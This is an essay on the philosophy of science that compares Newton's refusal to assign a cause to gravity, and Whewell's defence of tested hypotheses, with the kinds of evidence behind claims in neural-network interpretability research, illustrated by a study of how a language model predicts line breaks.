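# Newton's "I frame no hypotheses" and mechanistic claims about neural networks

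## Laws, causes and mechanisms in the study of neural networks

Isaac Newton added the phrase *Hypotheses non fingo*, usually translated "I frame no hypotheses", to the second edition of his *Principia* in 1713. He had shown that a single law of gravity accounts for the motions of planets, moons and comets, and he used the phrase to decline to say what causes gravity. William Whewell, a nineteenth-century historian and philosopher of science, answered that scientists need hypotheses about causes, but must keep them close to the facts and give them up when the facts contradict them. The disagreement is about what someone who has found a regularity may say about its cause.

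The same question arises for artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Anyone can measure what a network does. Researchers with access to its internal numbers can also study how it does it, and some publish accounts of the mechanism. They do not argue in Newton's terms, but a claim about a network, like a claim about gravity, can describe only a regularity or also explain what produces it. Evidence that amply supports the regularity may give little support to an account of its cause.

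### One behaviour, four descriptions

Much of the text that language models learn from, such as old emails, source code and court rulings, has a maximum line width, so a model that predicts the next piece of text has to predict where lines end. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, does this. The task is harder than it looks because the model receives text as a series of numbered chunks called tokens, mostly words or parts of words, and nothing in the input gives a token's length in characters. In one test prompt, lines run to at most 50 characters, and the last line so far, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", but adding it would take the line to 51 characters, so the right prediction is a line break. If the atomic number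 were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit.

The simplest description of this behaviour is a success rate. Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and put them back at fixed widths between 15 and 150 characters. By the third line of a passage, the model predicts the breaks in the right places with high probability, whatever the width. This is a behavioural regularity, a rule relating a model's inputs, size or training to its outputs. It is one kind of fitted regularity, which summarises observations over a tested range without explaining what produces them.

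The remaining descriptions concern the inside of the network. A network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training and normally stay fixed while the model runs. The intermediate numbers that the calculation produces, which differ for each input, are called activations. The calculation proceeds in layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer adds its results to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. Two kinds of component add to this total. An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a set of shares over the tokens so far, then adds a mixture of their contents in those proportions. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms each token's activations separately.

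Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the activations h after layer ℓ as a plain sum:

h(ℓ) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)]

Here h(0) is the input, and each bracket contains the contributions of one layer's heads and MLP. Because these contributions are summed, one can examine each component's separately.

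Researchers can also look for activations that accompany the behaviour. They usually use a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained on labelled examples to read some property off the activations. Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe to read the number of characters in the current line from the residual stream after an early layer. It reached an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect prediction. This is an internal regularity, meaning a relation between activations and inputs or outputs that is found without changing anything inside the model.

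To find out whether the count affects the output, researchers have to change it. One method is ablation, which deletes a component or a direction, for instance by setting its activations to zero, to see what gets worse. Activation patching is more precise. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy some activations from one run into the other, and measure the change in output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) gives the example of a model completing "the capital of France is" with activations from the same sentence about Italy. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the copied activations matter to the difference between the two prompts. The test gives no information about what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

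Gurnee and colleagues used both methods to measure intervention effects. They deleted the few dimensions of activation space that vary most with the character count, and compared this with deleting the same number of random dimensions. Deleting the character-count dimensions made prediction much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly affected it elsewhere. In the aluminum prompt, they also subtracted the average activations for a count of 42 and added the average for some other count. Doing this in just six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

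A mechanistic account is more ambitious. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, adopt the philosophers William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen's definition of a mechanism as something that performs its function through its parts, their operations and the way they are organised. The account of line-breaking includes all of these. A few attention heads in the first layer each roughly estimate the character count from the previous line break. In effect, they multiply the number of tokens since then by the average token length, about four characters, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. No single head estimates the count well, but the sum of five tracks it with an R² of 0.93.

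Other heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare the count with the line width. Each rotates one representation so that it lines up with the other when the count is slightly below the width. The model needs several heads with different offsets because a single head would give much the same output with 5 characters left as with 17. Late in the network, the number of characters left and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from those that don't.

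This account led to a test that the other descriptions would hardly have suggested. In other texts, some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", a marker in listings of changes to code. Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without altering the line's length, and the predicted probability of a line break fell sharply. They also tried 180 two-character strings. Most lowered the probability only moderately and left the line break as the top prediction. The few that substantially disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols or delimiters.

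The account is still incomplete. It leaves out the MLPs because the attention heads affect the count four times as much, and it does not establish how the model derives one line width from several earlier lines of slightly different lengths.

### Why looking inside is not enough

Regularities occur inside a network as well as between its inputs and outputs, so an internal measurement does not necessarily reveal a mechanism. The probe is an example. Gurnee and colleagues warn against inferring from a straight-line fit, even one as good as 0.985, that the count rises along a single direction. They found that the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a curve that twists through six dimensions. A probe can find only what the researcher thought to look for, and they admit that their first attempt, with probes and patching alone, made little progress. In hindsight, they had been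 training probes for quantities that the model does not cleanly represent, such as a blend of token position and line width.

A regularity inside a network, like any fitted regularity, holds over a limited range. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports how well a helix, a corkscrew curve, describes a language model's activations for character counts. The helix fits fairly well between 20 and 150 characters, with an R² of 0.69, but R² drops to 0.18 when the range extends to 300. Someone who had only the first figure would have a usable law but wouldn't know where it stops holding.

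Sharkey and colleagues also point out that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and they would use probes only to generate hypotheses. For a similar problem in the brain, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work on human vision in which an object's category could be decoded from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, insist on distinguishing decodability from the effect of a change. So a probe result has the same standing as a success rate, because it is a fitted regularity about activations.

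Intervention effects come closer to identifying a mechanism, since they show that something matters to the output, but they still fall short. Barez and colleagues write that showing an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker claim than identifying the behaviour's mechanism. The reason, according to Hu and colleagues, is that the same effect can fit several accounts of what the altered component does.

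### Features, circuits and abstractions

Some terms in mechanistic accounts imply more than they seem to. The basic term is "feature", a direction or subspace in activation space that researchers treat as a unit of representation. They prefer features to single neurons because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. For Joshi and colleagues, a feature is a subspace, and whether it means anything is a further empirical question, but Barez and colleagues require that its activation both predict a concept and causally affect the behaviour connected with it. "We found a feature for the character count" may therefore report only an internal regularity under the first definition, while under the second it implies that intervening on the feature changes the related behaviour.

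Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a very large set. In its standard form the training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where h is the original activations, ĥ the reconstruction, z the strengths of the features, and λ the price of using many of them at once. In the line-breaking study a close relative of this method, with ten million features, yielded ten that follow the position in the line. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, for example, and its neighbour from about 45 to 65. Nothing in the formula refers to the model's output. A feature fresh from a sparse autoencoder is therefore an internal regularity, however apt its label, until someone alters it and watches what happens.

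Steering is one way to test whether a feature causes a behaviour. The researcher adds the feature's direction to the model's activations while it runs, or subtracts it, and sees whether the behaviour changes accordingly. Barez and colleagues describe a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests. They add that this success does not show that the direction is the model's only or complete representation of refusal.

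A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that its discoverers say carries out a task. Some researchers look for the smallest set of attention heads and MLPs that reproduces the model's performance on a collection of examples. Others trace how features combine to produce one answer to one prompt. Gurnee and colleagues used this second method to find the main stages of line-breaking after their first attempt stalled. Software can now do part of the search, but Sharkey and colleagues note that one such program identifies the relevant components without describing what each does. Researchers must still work out those functions to complete a mechanistic account.

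Causal abstraction is a stricter way of stating the finished claim. It maps the network onto a simpler algorithm and requires that matching interventions on the two have matching effects. For line-breaking, the algorithm's variables might be the count, the line width and the length of the next word. If researchers set the count to 30 in the algorithm and install the activations for a count of 30 in the network, both should break the line or neither should. The same should hold for other counts and for changes to the other two variables.

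### What is hidden in a network

Newton could observe the planets but could not move them. A researcher with a network's weights is in a far better position. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, an essay from 2021, lists the advantages even over the laboratory study of brains: one can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as one likes, without noise, return to exactly the same neurons later, and read off the strength of every connection. Any part can also be altered and the run repeated. (All this presupposes access. Outsiders studying a company's closed model can choose its inputs and read its outputs, and otherwise they are about as well placed as the astronomer.)

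A weight multiplies the number that reaches it, so nobody needs a hypothesis about what it does. In one sense, then, we already know the full cause of every output, which is the input, the weights and a very large amount of arithmetic. Writing all this out would give a complete and correct causal history, but it would not explain how the model computes where to end a line. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the weights to a compiled program, the machine instructions that remain when the programmer's own version, with its named variables, is gone. Every instruction can be read, but the program's organisation is hidden, including which multiplications belong together and what they jointly compute.

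Explaining gravity by an invisible fluid meant positing something no one had observed. A mechanistic account of a neural network is instead a claim that a particular way of grouping its observable steps captures how the behaviour comes about. Such a claim is much easier to test than one about an unseen fluid, but it can still be wrong. More than one grouping may also work. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, describe the same character count both as ten overlapping features and as one continuous curve, and they regard the two as views of a single object.

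Hu and colleagues separate the inferences in much the same way. They distinguish the information present in a network's activations from the information the network uses, and the role of a component from the organisation of many roles into a mechanism. They ask for separate evidence at each step. A published result may come with a success rate, a probe score, a patching experiment, a circuit diagram or some mixture of these. That evidence determines whether the result can be described as a behavioural regularity, an internal regularity, an intervention effect or a mechanistic account.

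## Newton's position: a law can be asserted while its cause is unknown

Newton's refusal to explain gravity comes near the end of the General Scholium, a closing essay of about 1,150 Latin words that he added to the *Principia* twenty-six years after the first edition. Newton Project Canada's *Brief Guide to the General Scholium* (2013) lists three disputes behind the essay: Newton's quarrel with the physics and method of René Descartes, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz's complaint about Newton's idea of God, and an English controversy over the doctrine of the Trinity. The quarrel with Descartes best explains the refusal.

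Descartes had taught that a whirlpool, or vortex, of fine matter carries the planets round the Sun. Many natural philosophers of the time wanted causes of this kind, with matter pushing on matter. But according to Smeenk and Schliesser, in *Newton's Principia*, Descartes's followers never made the theory precise enough to rival Johannes Kepler's account of the planets' motions. In *The General Scholium*, Newton works out how the fluid would have to move and finds three incompatible requirements. For each planet to speed up near the Sun as it does, the time a layer of fluid takes to go round must grow as the square of its distance from the Sun. For the planets' years to have the right lengths, that time must grow as the distance to the power 3/2. For the small vortices around Jupiter and Saturn to float undisturbed in the large one, every layer must take the same time. Comets are a further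 problem for the theory, because they cut across the planets' paths in all directions.

The vortex theory gave a cause for the motions but described them incorrectly. Newton's critics wanted to know the cause behind his law, even though it described the motions correctly.

### "Not yet"

In Andrew Motte's 1729 English translation, Newton says that he has not been able to discover the cause of gravity's properties from phenomena, "and I frame no hypotheses". *Does Newton feign an hypothesis*, an essay by Kirsten Walsh, lists "frame", "make", "imagine" and "devise" among the translations of the Latin verb *fingo*, and reports that experts favour "feign". Newton published several hypotheses, so he would have been wrong to say that he never made any up. But to feign a hypothesis is to invent one and pass it off as knowledge, and he could refuse to do that while still speculating.

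He goes on to define a hypothesis as anything not deduced from the phenomena, and says it has no place in "experimental philosophy", whether it is metaphysical or physical, and whether it appeals to hidden qualities or to mechanisms. Under this definition, whether a claim is a hypothesis depends on its support, regardless of its content. Even the most sensible mechanical explanation is a hypothesis until someone derives it from observations, and the same test applies to an invisible fluid.

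In the Latin text of 1713, *The General Scholium to Isaac Newton's Principia*, Newton twice writes *nondum* ("not yet"), which is easy to miss in English. He has not yet assigned a cause to gravity, and he has not yet been able to deduce the reason for its properties. He doesn't call the cause unknowable, or tell others to stop looking. He also sets out conditions that it must meet. It must reach the centres of the Sun and planets without losing strength. It must act on all the matter in a body, whereas a fluid pushing from outside would act on the surface. Its effect must fall off as the square of the distance, at least as far out as Saturn.

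Newton went further in a private letter of 1693 to the scholar Richard Bentley, which Merz (1906) quotes. He called it absurd that one body should act on another across a vacuum with nothing to convey the force. He wrote that gravity must have some agent, but left his readers to consider whether it is material or immaterial.

### The phenomena, the force and its cause

Newton's position depends on distinguishing three kinds of claim. The first describes phenomena, such as how a planet's speed varies along its orbit. Smeenk and Schliesser point out that by "phenomena" Newton means lawlike regularities inferred from many observations. The second asserts that a force, gravity, produces the motions. The third would explain what produces gravity. Newton makes the first two kinds of claim but declines to assert anything about gravity's cause beyond the conditions just listed.

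Newton therefore did more than describe motions mathematically. He wrote in the General Scholium that gravity "does really exist" and accounts for the motions of the heavenly bodies and the sea. Walsh asks whether gravity, as the cause of those motions, was itself a hypothesis. By Newton's definition it was not, provided that he had really deduced it from the phenomena.

### From the planets to a falling stone

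The argument is in Book 3 of the *Principia* (*The Mathematical Principles*). It starts from Kepler's area rule, which says that a line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Newton had proved that this happens only if the force on the planet points at the Sun. The path can be treated as a series of short straight steps, each taking the same time. With no force, every step would continue the last one at the same length, and the triangles that the steps make with the Sun would have equal areas because they have equal bases and the same height. A tug straight toward the Sun at the start of a step shifts the far corner of that step's triangle parallel to the line between planet and Sun, which leaves the area unchanged. A tug to either side of that line would change the area.

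To find how the force varies with distance, Newton compares different planets. A body moving in a circle of radius r, once round in a time T, accelerates towards the centre at

a = 4π²r/T²

Kepler had also found that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its mean distance from the Sun. Putting T² ∝ r³ into the formula gives a ∝ 1/r². Kepler's relation fit the observed distances well but not perfectly. Jupiter's period of 4,332.5 days implies a distance 5.2010 times the Earth's, while Kepler got 5.1965 from observation and the French astronomer Ismaël Boulliau got 5.2252.

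A more sensitive check uses the point at which a planet is farthest from the Sun. If the force varies as the distance to the power n, a nearly circular orbit returns to its farthest point after an angle of

360° / √(3 + n)

With n = −2, this is exactly one revolution, so the orbit does not turn. With n = −2.01, the orbit would turn by about 1.8° each time, and astronomers would soon notice. They saw hardly any such turning in the planets' orbits. The Moon's orbit does turn, by about 3° a month. Newton attributed this to the Sun's pull, although his calculation gave only half of it. The French mathematician Alexis-Claude Clairaut found the other half in the late 1740s by carrying the calculation further.

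Newton then used the Moon to connect the force on the planets with the weight of ordinary things. He took the Moon's distance as 60 times the Earth's radius, its orbital period as 27 days, 7 hours and 43 minutes, and the Earth's circumference as 123,249,600 Paris feet. From these he calculated that if the Moon stopped moving in its orbit, it would fall about 15 1/12 feet in the first minute, after a small correction for the Sun's pull.

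If the force varies as the inverse square of the distance, it is 60 × 60 = 3,600 times stronger at the Earth's surface than at the Moon, so a body at the surface should fall 3,600 × 15 1/12 feet in a minute. The distance fallen increases as the square of the time, so in one second, a sixtieth of a minute, the body should fall 3,600 times less far, or 15 1/12 feet. The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens had already used pendulums to work out the actual distance, which was just over 15 feet 1 inch and matches the prediction to within a fraction of an inch.

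The match is closer than the data justified. Most of the estimates Newton cites put the Moon between 59 and a little over 60 Earth radii away, and the predicted fall varies as the cube of that number. Choosing 59 would have given about 14.3 feet, and 60½ about 15.5. But his conclusion needs far less precision. If the force that holds the Moon in orbit were separate from weight, both would act on a stone near the ground, and it would fall about 30 feet in the first second. Since it falls 15, Newton concludes that there is only one force, and calls it gravity.

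He then extends it. He hung two equal wooden boxes on eleven-foot threads, put wood in one and the same weight of gold in the other, and watched them swing together for a long time. He did the same with silver, lead, glass, sand, salt, water and wheat. A difference of one part in a thousand between a body's weight and its quantity of matter would have shown up, and none did. By the seventh proposition of Book 3 he has reached a law for all bodies, which in modern notation is

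F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

One step in Newton's argument for universal gravity troubled his editor, Roger Cotes. Newton argued that if the Sun pulls a planet, the planet must pull the Sun equally, because every action has an equal and opposite reaction. Cotes objected that an invisible hand might be holding the planet in its orbit, in which case the reaction would act on the hand and not on the Sun. Smeenk and Schliesser think that Cotes had found a real gap. Newton had no argument from phenomena that gravity is an interaction between the two bodies, and seems to have needed a hypothesis about its nature. Asserting a force is therefore harder to separate from explaining it than the General Scholium suggests. In their reading, Newton did not consider the case for universal gravity complete at this point, and the rest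 of Book 3, on the tides, the Moon, comets and the shape of the Earth, is part of the evidence for it.

### The four rules

Newton's reply to Cotes, in March 1713, was that an objector must draw on some experiment or phenomenon and not on "a mere Hypothesis". This was an early version of the last of his four Rules of Reasoning, which in paraphrase are:

1. Admit only causes that are both true and sufficient to explain the appearances, and no more of them than necessary.
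2. As far as possible, assign the same causes to the same effects.
3. If a quality doesn't vary in degree, and belongs to every body within reach of experiment, treat it as belonging to all bodies everywhere.
4. Treat propositions drawn from phenomena by induction as exactly or very nearly true, whatever contrary hypotheses anyone can imagine, until other phenomena make them more accurate or reveal exceptions.

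Newton cites Rules 1 and 2 in the Moon test to conclude that the force holding the Moon in its orbit is the same as gravity on Earth, because the two agree in every way he can measure. Whewell later criticised these rules. Newton then uses Rule 3 to extend gravity from the bodies he could test to all matter.

Under Rule 4, which Newton added in the third edition of 1726, a new observation can force a law to be refined or limited, but the mere possibility of another explanation cannot. This doesn't make the law certain. The philosopher George Smith, in *Closing the Loop*, points out that Newton says to *regard* such propositions as true, which is a policy for continuing research. Such a policy can be reasonable even if the proposition turns out to be false. Its drawback is that an alternative nobody has evidence for today may still be the right one. Smeenk and Schliesser found no explicit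 discussion of this rule from the eighteenth century.

### Seven good fits

Around 1680, predictive accuracy gave astronomers little reason to prefer the area rule to its alternatives. Smith counts seven ways of calculating planetary orbits that Newton knew at the time, from six astronomers: Kepler, Boulliau, Jeremiah Horrocks, Thomas Streete, Nicolaus Mercator and Vincent Wing, who devised two. All seven used ellipses and differed mainly in how they located the planet on its ellipse at a given time. Kepler and Horrocks used the area rule, and the others used various geometrical devices. All seven were accurate to about five minutes of arc, a sixth of the Moon's apparent width, and the best tables on the whole were Streete's, which didn't use the area rule.

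Fit alone therefore gave Newton no reason to prefer his starting point. He also knew it was only approximate. In a draft from the mid-1680s he wrote that the planets neither move exactly in ellipses nor travel twice along the same orbit, because they all disturb one another. Smith regards the *Principia* as a sustained response to this difficulty. Newton took care to use inferences that still hold approximately when their premises are slightly wrong. For example, if the areas are very nearly equal, the force points very nearly at the Sun. Unlike many textbooks, he avoided inferring the inverse-square law from the elliptical shape of the orbits, because a nearly elliptical orbit does not guarantee a nearly inverse-square force.

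The law of gravity then gave the area rule support that its rivals lacked, by implying that a planet would obey the rule exactly if no other body disturbed it. A supporter of Boulliau's construction would have had to derive a force from it, then show under what conditions the construction would hold exactly. This is a reason to prefer the area rule, but not a conclusive one, since somebody might have managed to do that.

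### How gravity became more than a good fit

Smith's main argument is that, over the next two centuries, the best evidence for Newton's law came from discrepancies between the positions astronomers predicted from it and the positions they observed. The usual story is that astronomers gained confidence in the law as predictions and observations agreed. Smith replies that there was some recognised discrepancy for nearly all of that time.

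If the law is exact, and the observations and arithmetic are sound, any systematic error in a prediction must come from something in the world that the calculation left out. With a fitted curve, such an error may only show that someone chose the wrong kind of curve. Astronomers using the law therefore treated each discrepancy as a sign of a missing force or other neglected physical detail. To keep this from becoming an excuse, they looked for other effects of the proposed source. Once they had confirmed the source, they added it to the calculation. This often exposed a smaller discrepancy, and they started again.

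The Earth's rotation shows better than Neptune, the famous example, how much such a success can support. In 1919 the astronomer Ernest Brown published a theory of the Moon's motion containing more than 1,400 separate effects of gravity. To match the observations, it still needed one term with no basis in gravity, which Brown called the Great Empirical Term. Without it, the Moon strayed from its calculated position by up to 15 seconds of arc (1/240 of a degree), in a wave lasting about 225 years.

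Brown saw two possible explanations: an unknown force was acting on the Moon, or the clock was wrong. Astronomers told the time by the Earth's rotation, so if that sped up and slowed down, every body in the sky would seem to drift from its predicted place. An irregular clock would therefore produce the same 225-year wave in the motions of the planets, while a force on the Moon would not. The size of the wave would depend on how fast each body moves, so it would be about a third as large for Mercury as for the Moon, and smaller still for Venus and the Sun.

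In 1939 Harold Spencer Jones reexamined the records and found matching fluctuations in the apparent motions of Mercury, Venus and the Sun, so the cause was the Earth's rotation. Astronomers stopped using that rotation as their standard of time in 1950, and atomic clocks have since confirmed directly that it fluctuates.

Spencer Jones could see these small waves only because earlier astronomers had already subtracted hundreds of larger gravitational effects, in separate calculations for the Moon and the planets. If many of those effects had been wrong, the remainders would probably not have agreed. Smith argues that the eventual evidence was stronger because Brown's theory did not fit the observations. If it had fit from the start, one could have suspected that the match came from adjusting constants. The result did not depend on Newton's theory alone, however, since Spencer Jones first corrected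 Mercury's orbit using Albert Einstein's.

### What survived Einstein

Einstein's general theory of relativity replaced Newton's theory of gravity in 1915. On Smith's account, Newton's law is not exact anywhere, and some of its deepest assumptions are false. Gravity in the solar system is unusually weak and almost unchanging, so the evidence was unrepresentative in a way nobody could have known. The two theories give nearly the same results in such conditions, and two centuries of severe testing had therefore not ruled out an alternative that nobody had yet thought of.

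But the discoveries that astronomers had made with Newton's law survived. Neptune still disturbs Uranus. Jupiter and Saturn still drift ahead of and behind their average positions over nearly 900 years because of how their slightly off-centre orbits are arranged. If the orbits were concentric circles, the drift would be much smaller. This is a claim about what would happen if some detail were different. Astronomers couldn't move the planets to test it, so they had to establish it by calculation and comparison. Smith considers such claims the most secure knowledge that the first two centuries of gravity research produced.

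Newton's idea of gravity as a force has held up less well. He assumed that one can always tell a body falling under gravity from one coasting with no force on it, but according to Einstein's theory, this is not always possible. Newton's statement that gravity "does really exist" is therefore still right if it means that the motions of bodies depend, very nearly as he described, on where other bodies are, but wrong if it means that a force pulls them away from the paths they would otherwise follow.

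Some parts of the law had also received less testing than its reputation suggested. Under the law, a body's pull is proportional to its mass. But astronomers calculated the planets' masses from their pulls, so successful predictions of orbits could not confirm this proportionality. Decisive evidence came from laboratory experiments that varied the masses, and these experiments began only in the second half of the nineteenth century.

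### Was gravity an occult quality?

Many of Newton's contemporaries found a force without a mechanism unacceptable. In 1688, a French reviewer praised the *Principia* as the most perfect mechanics imaginable and asked Newton to supply a physics to go with it.

Leibniz was harsher in a letter that an English weekly printed in May 1712. He compared a planet kept in its orbit by matter that constantly drives it towards the Sun with one kept there by God alone, which he considered a miracle. Newton drafted an indignant answer to the editor, which the Newton Project has transcribed. Leibniz later repeated the charge to Newton's ally Samuel Clarke. According to Eamon's *Gravity*, Leibniz said that Newton's theory required a constant miracle and accused Newton of making gravity a "Scholastic occult quality", a hidden power of the sort that medieval philosophers had invoked.

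*Gravity, Occult Qualities, and Newton's Ontology of Powers* is about one of Newton's replies, that gravity is no more mysterious than inertia or impenetrability. Those who wanted everything explained by collisions relied on the fact that two bodies cannot occupy the same place, without explaining it. In his comments on Rule 3, Newton adds that the evidence for universal gravitation is stronger than the evidence for impenetrability, because astronomers could observe the heavenly bodies attracting one another but nobody had tested whether they were impenetrable. Clarke conceded that the cause of gravity was hidden, but argued that something which acts regularly and constantly may still count as natural, even if it is invisible and works by no mechanism.

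Leibniz was right that Newton had not explained the cause of gravity, but that did not make gravity an occult quality in the bad sense, one that only renames the effect it is supposed to explain. Newton inferred gravity from orbits and used it to calculate how fast a stone falls. Leibniz's charge would be fair against someone who thought gravity needed no further explanation, but Newton thought it did. Leibniz's version of the vortex theory did, however, explain why the planets all orbit in the same direction and in nearly the same plane. Newton's laws did not explain this arrangement, which he attributed to God.

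Huygens made a more serious objection. He accepted an inverse-square force towards the Sun and planets, but rejected the claim that every particle of matter attracts every other. Both men expected the Earth's rotation to flatten it at the poles, but Newton's universal attraction implied more flattening and a larger change in surface gravity between equator and pole. Trials of pendulum clocks at sea seemed at first to favour Huygens. About half a century after the *Principia*, measurements by expeditions to Lapland and Peru settled the question in Newton's favour, although the cause of gravity was still unknown.

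### Speculation, marked as such

Newton speculated freely about causes and put many of his guesses in a series of "Queries" at the end of the *Opticks*, his book on light. In Query 30 he asks whether light and solid bodies can turn into each other, and in Query 31 he asks whether the small particles of bodies have powers by which they act at a distance on light and on one another. Phrasing such ideas as questions let him publish them without claiming to have established them, and his argument for the law of gravity does not rest on them.

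Newton did not always maintain this separation perfectly. In his first publication, on colours, he insisted that he was offering a strict consequence of experiments, not a hypothesis. Yet Walsh observes that the idea that light consists of particles underlay the theory. She concludes elsewhere that his refusal to frame hypotheses was aimed at causal hypotheses that people use to illustrate a more abstract theory, not at hypotheses in general.

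The General Scholium supports a narrow reading of "I frame no hypotheses." Its last paragraph, just after that statement, describes a "most subtle Spirit" hidden in all solid bodies, which might make particles stick together, produce electrical attraction, bend and reflect light, and carry sensations along the nerves. The book ends with Newton admitting that he lacks the experiments to determine the laws by which this spirit acts.

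## Whewell's position: propose causes, keep them close to the facts, and give them up when they fail

In *On the Philosophy of Discovery* (1860), Whewell agreed with Newton that scientists should look for the laws of phenomena before their causes, and that a general law is worth having even if its cause remains unknown. He thought that nobody before Newton had stated this so clearly or supported it with such striking examples. But he called the refusal to frame hypotheses "superstitious and self-destructive", and suspected that Descartes's rash assumptions had given Newton a horror of the word "hypothesis". Both judgments come from a chapter on Newton that Whewell had first written for *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences* (1840, enlarged in 1847).

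Whewell thought hypotheses were necessary because observations don't show how they are connected. He compared them to loose pearls, which need someone to supply a string. Kepler had the recorded positions of Mars, but he had to supply the idea of an ellipse himself. He tried nineteen hypotheses about the planet's motion, and calculated the results of each, before he reached the right one. Newton worked in the same way, although he said he framed no hypotheses. He supposed that a force towards the Sun weakens as the square of the distance, that all the bodies of the solar system attract one another, and that the force of each body arises from every part of it. He then confirmed these suppositions by calculation.

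Newton and Whewell disagreed partly because they used the word "hypothesis" differently. Newton meant any proposition not deduced from phenomena, which excluded confirmed laws. Whewell meant a supposition proposed to bind facts together and then tested. But they also disagreed about how people make discoveries. Newton described discovery as induction from experiments to general conclusions. Whewell thought Newton left out the choice of the idea that connects the facts because he was afraid of seeming to encourage invention.

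Whewell often called such ideas guesses, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell*, he did not mean blind guesswork. He thought that discoverers infer their hypotheses from the facts, and he dismissed conjectures formed in any other way as hasty. However, he also wrote that most people can find right guesses only by trying wrong ones.

### The two conditions

Whewell put two conditions on the use of hypotheses. A hypothesis must be close to the facts, with no "other arbitrary and untried facts" in between, and its author must be ready to give it up "as soon as the facts refuse to confirm it".

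A hypothesis can be bold and still be close to the facts in this sense. A force that reaches from the Sun to Saturn is a bold idea, but Newton could derive the planets' motions from it using geometry and measured quantities. The vortex theory needed further suppositions at every step, as Whewell showed in an 1851 essay on how hypotheses change.

Descartes had explained why things fall by a vortex of fine matter around the Earth. This matter tends to fly outwards and so presses ordinary bodies inwards, much as water pushes a light body up. But a fluid turning about the Earth's axis should press bodies towards the axis, whereas they actually fall towards the Earth's centre. Huygens therefore supposed that the particles circle the Earth in every direction. He calculated that they must move 17 times as fast as the Earth's surface at the equator, circling the Earth once every 85 minutes. Particles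 moving that fast ought to sweep away everything on the ground, but Huygens answered that their motions in different directions cancel out.

The theory also implied that the least dense bodies should be the heaviest. To avoid this, its defenders distinguished two meanings of density. When the experimenter Saulmon whirled objects in a fluid, the heaviest moved outwards most strongly, the opposite of what the theory required. With each reply, the defenders preserved the vortex theory by adding something else that nobody had observed, and an account of a neural network can go wrong in the same way.

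Whewell's model for the other condition was Kepler, who was never reluctant to drop a conjecture because of the labour he had spent on it. Taken literally, "refuse to confirm" means that a scientist should give up a hypothesis that the facts merely fail to support, as well as one that they contradict. Elsewhere Whewell asks only that people abandon a hypothesis when it disagrees with what happens.

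Whewell thought a false hypothesis could still have value. People once explained pumps, siphons, bellows and cupping glasses by saying that nature abhors a vacuum. The real cause is air pressure, but the old doctrine had correctly grouped facts that look very different, so the people who discovered air pressure could keep that grouping when they replaced the explanation.

### What makes a cause "true"?

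Newton's first Rule of Reasoning allows only causes that are both true and sufficient to explain the appearances. Whewell worked through what "true" might mean here, since the rule can hardly mean that scientists should pick the right cause when that is what they are trying to find.

Most readers took Newton's "true cause" to mean a cause already known from other evidence, as people knew gravity from falling bodies before Newton applied it to the Moon. Whewell objected that nobody could then discover a new cause. Chemists, for example, know chemical forces only through chemical phenomena. And if magnetism or some other force had completely masked gravity at the Earth's surface, Newton could still have inferred from Kepler's laws that the planets tend towards the Sun, and from their disturbances that they tend towards one another.

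Familiarity is also a poor guide to what is real. People once believed that electrified bodies had "electrical atmospheres" around them, because they could feel something like a spider's web on their hands and faces. The physicist Franz Aepinus proved that there were no atmospheres, only repulsion. He improved the science by replacing an apparently obvious cause with a hypothesis.

If a true cause only had to be of a familiar kind, the requirement would exclude nothing. Anyone who has watched an eddy in a stream has seen a fluid carry things round, so it would admit even Descartes's vortices, which Newton certainly meant to exclude.

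A true cause might also be one that someone has rigorously inferred. Whewell accepted this, but noticed that it removes the difference between "true" and "sufficient". We infer gravity on Earth from falling stones in the same way that we infer gravity in the heavens from orbits, so we can't use either one to establish that the other is a true cause.

Whewell concluded that the agreement between two inferences is what matters. He compared them to two witnesses, whose agreement is more convincing the more independent they are. He then rewrote Newton's rule so that we may provisionally assume a cause that accounts for one class of facts, and may hold it to be a true cause when a different class leads us to the same hypothesis. His version gives scientists more freedom than Newton's to propose causes, and a definite test for when to assert them.

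### Prediction and consilience

Whewell valued successful prediction highly, but he did not think it was enough to establish a theory. Ancient astronomers had explained the planets' motions by epicycles, small circles whose centres travel round larger circles, and correctly predicted eclipses with them. Newton's theory that particles of light have alternating "fits" predicted the colours of thin films. Chemists predicted the outcome of many reactions from phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies supposedly give off. All three theories were false. Whewell said that such predictions show that a theory contains a good deal of truth, but they concern the same kind of facts that suggested the theory.

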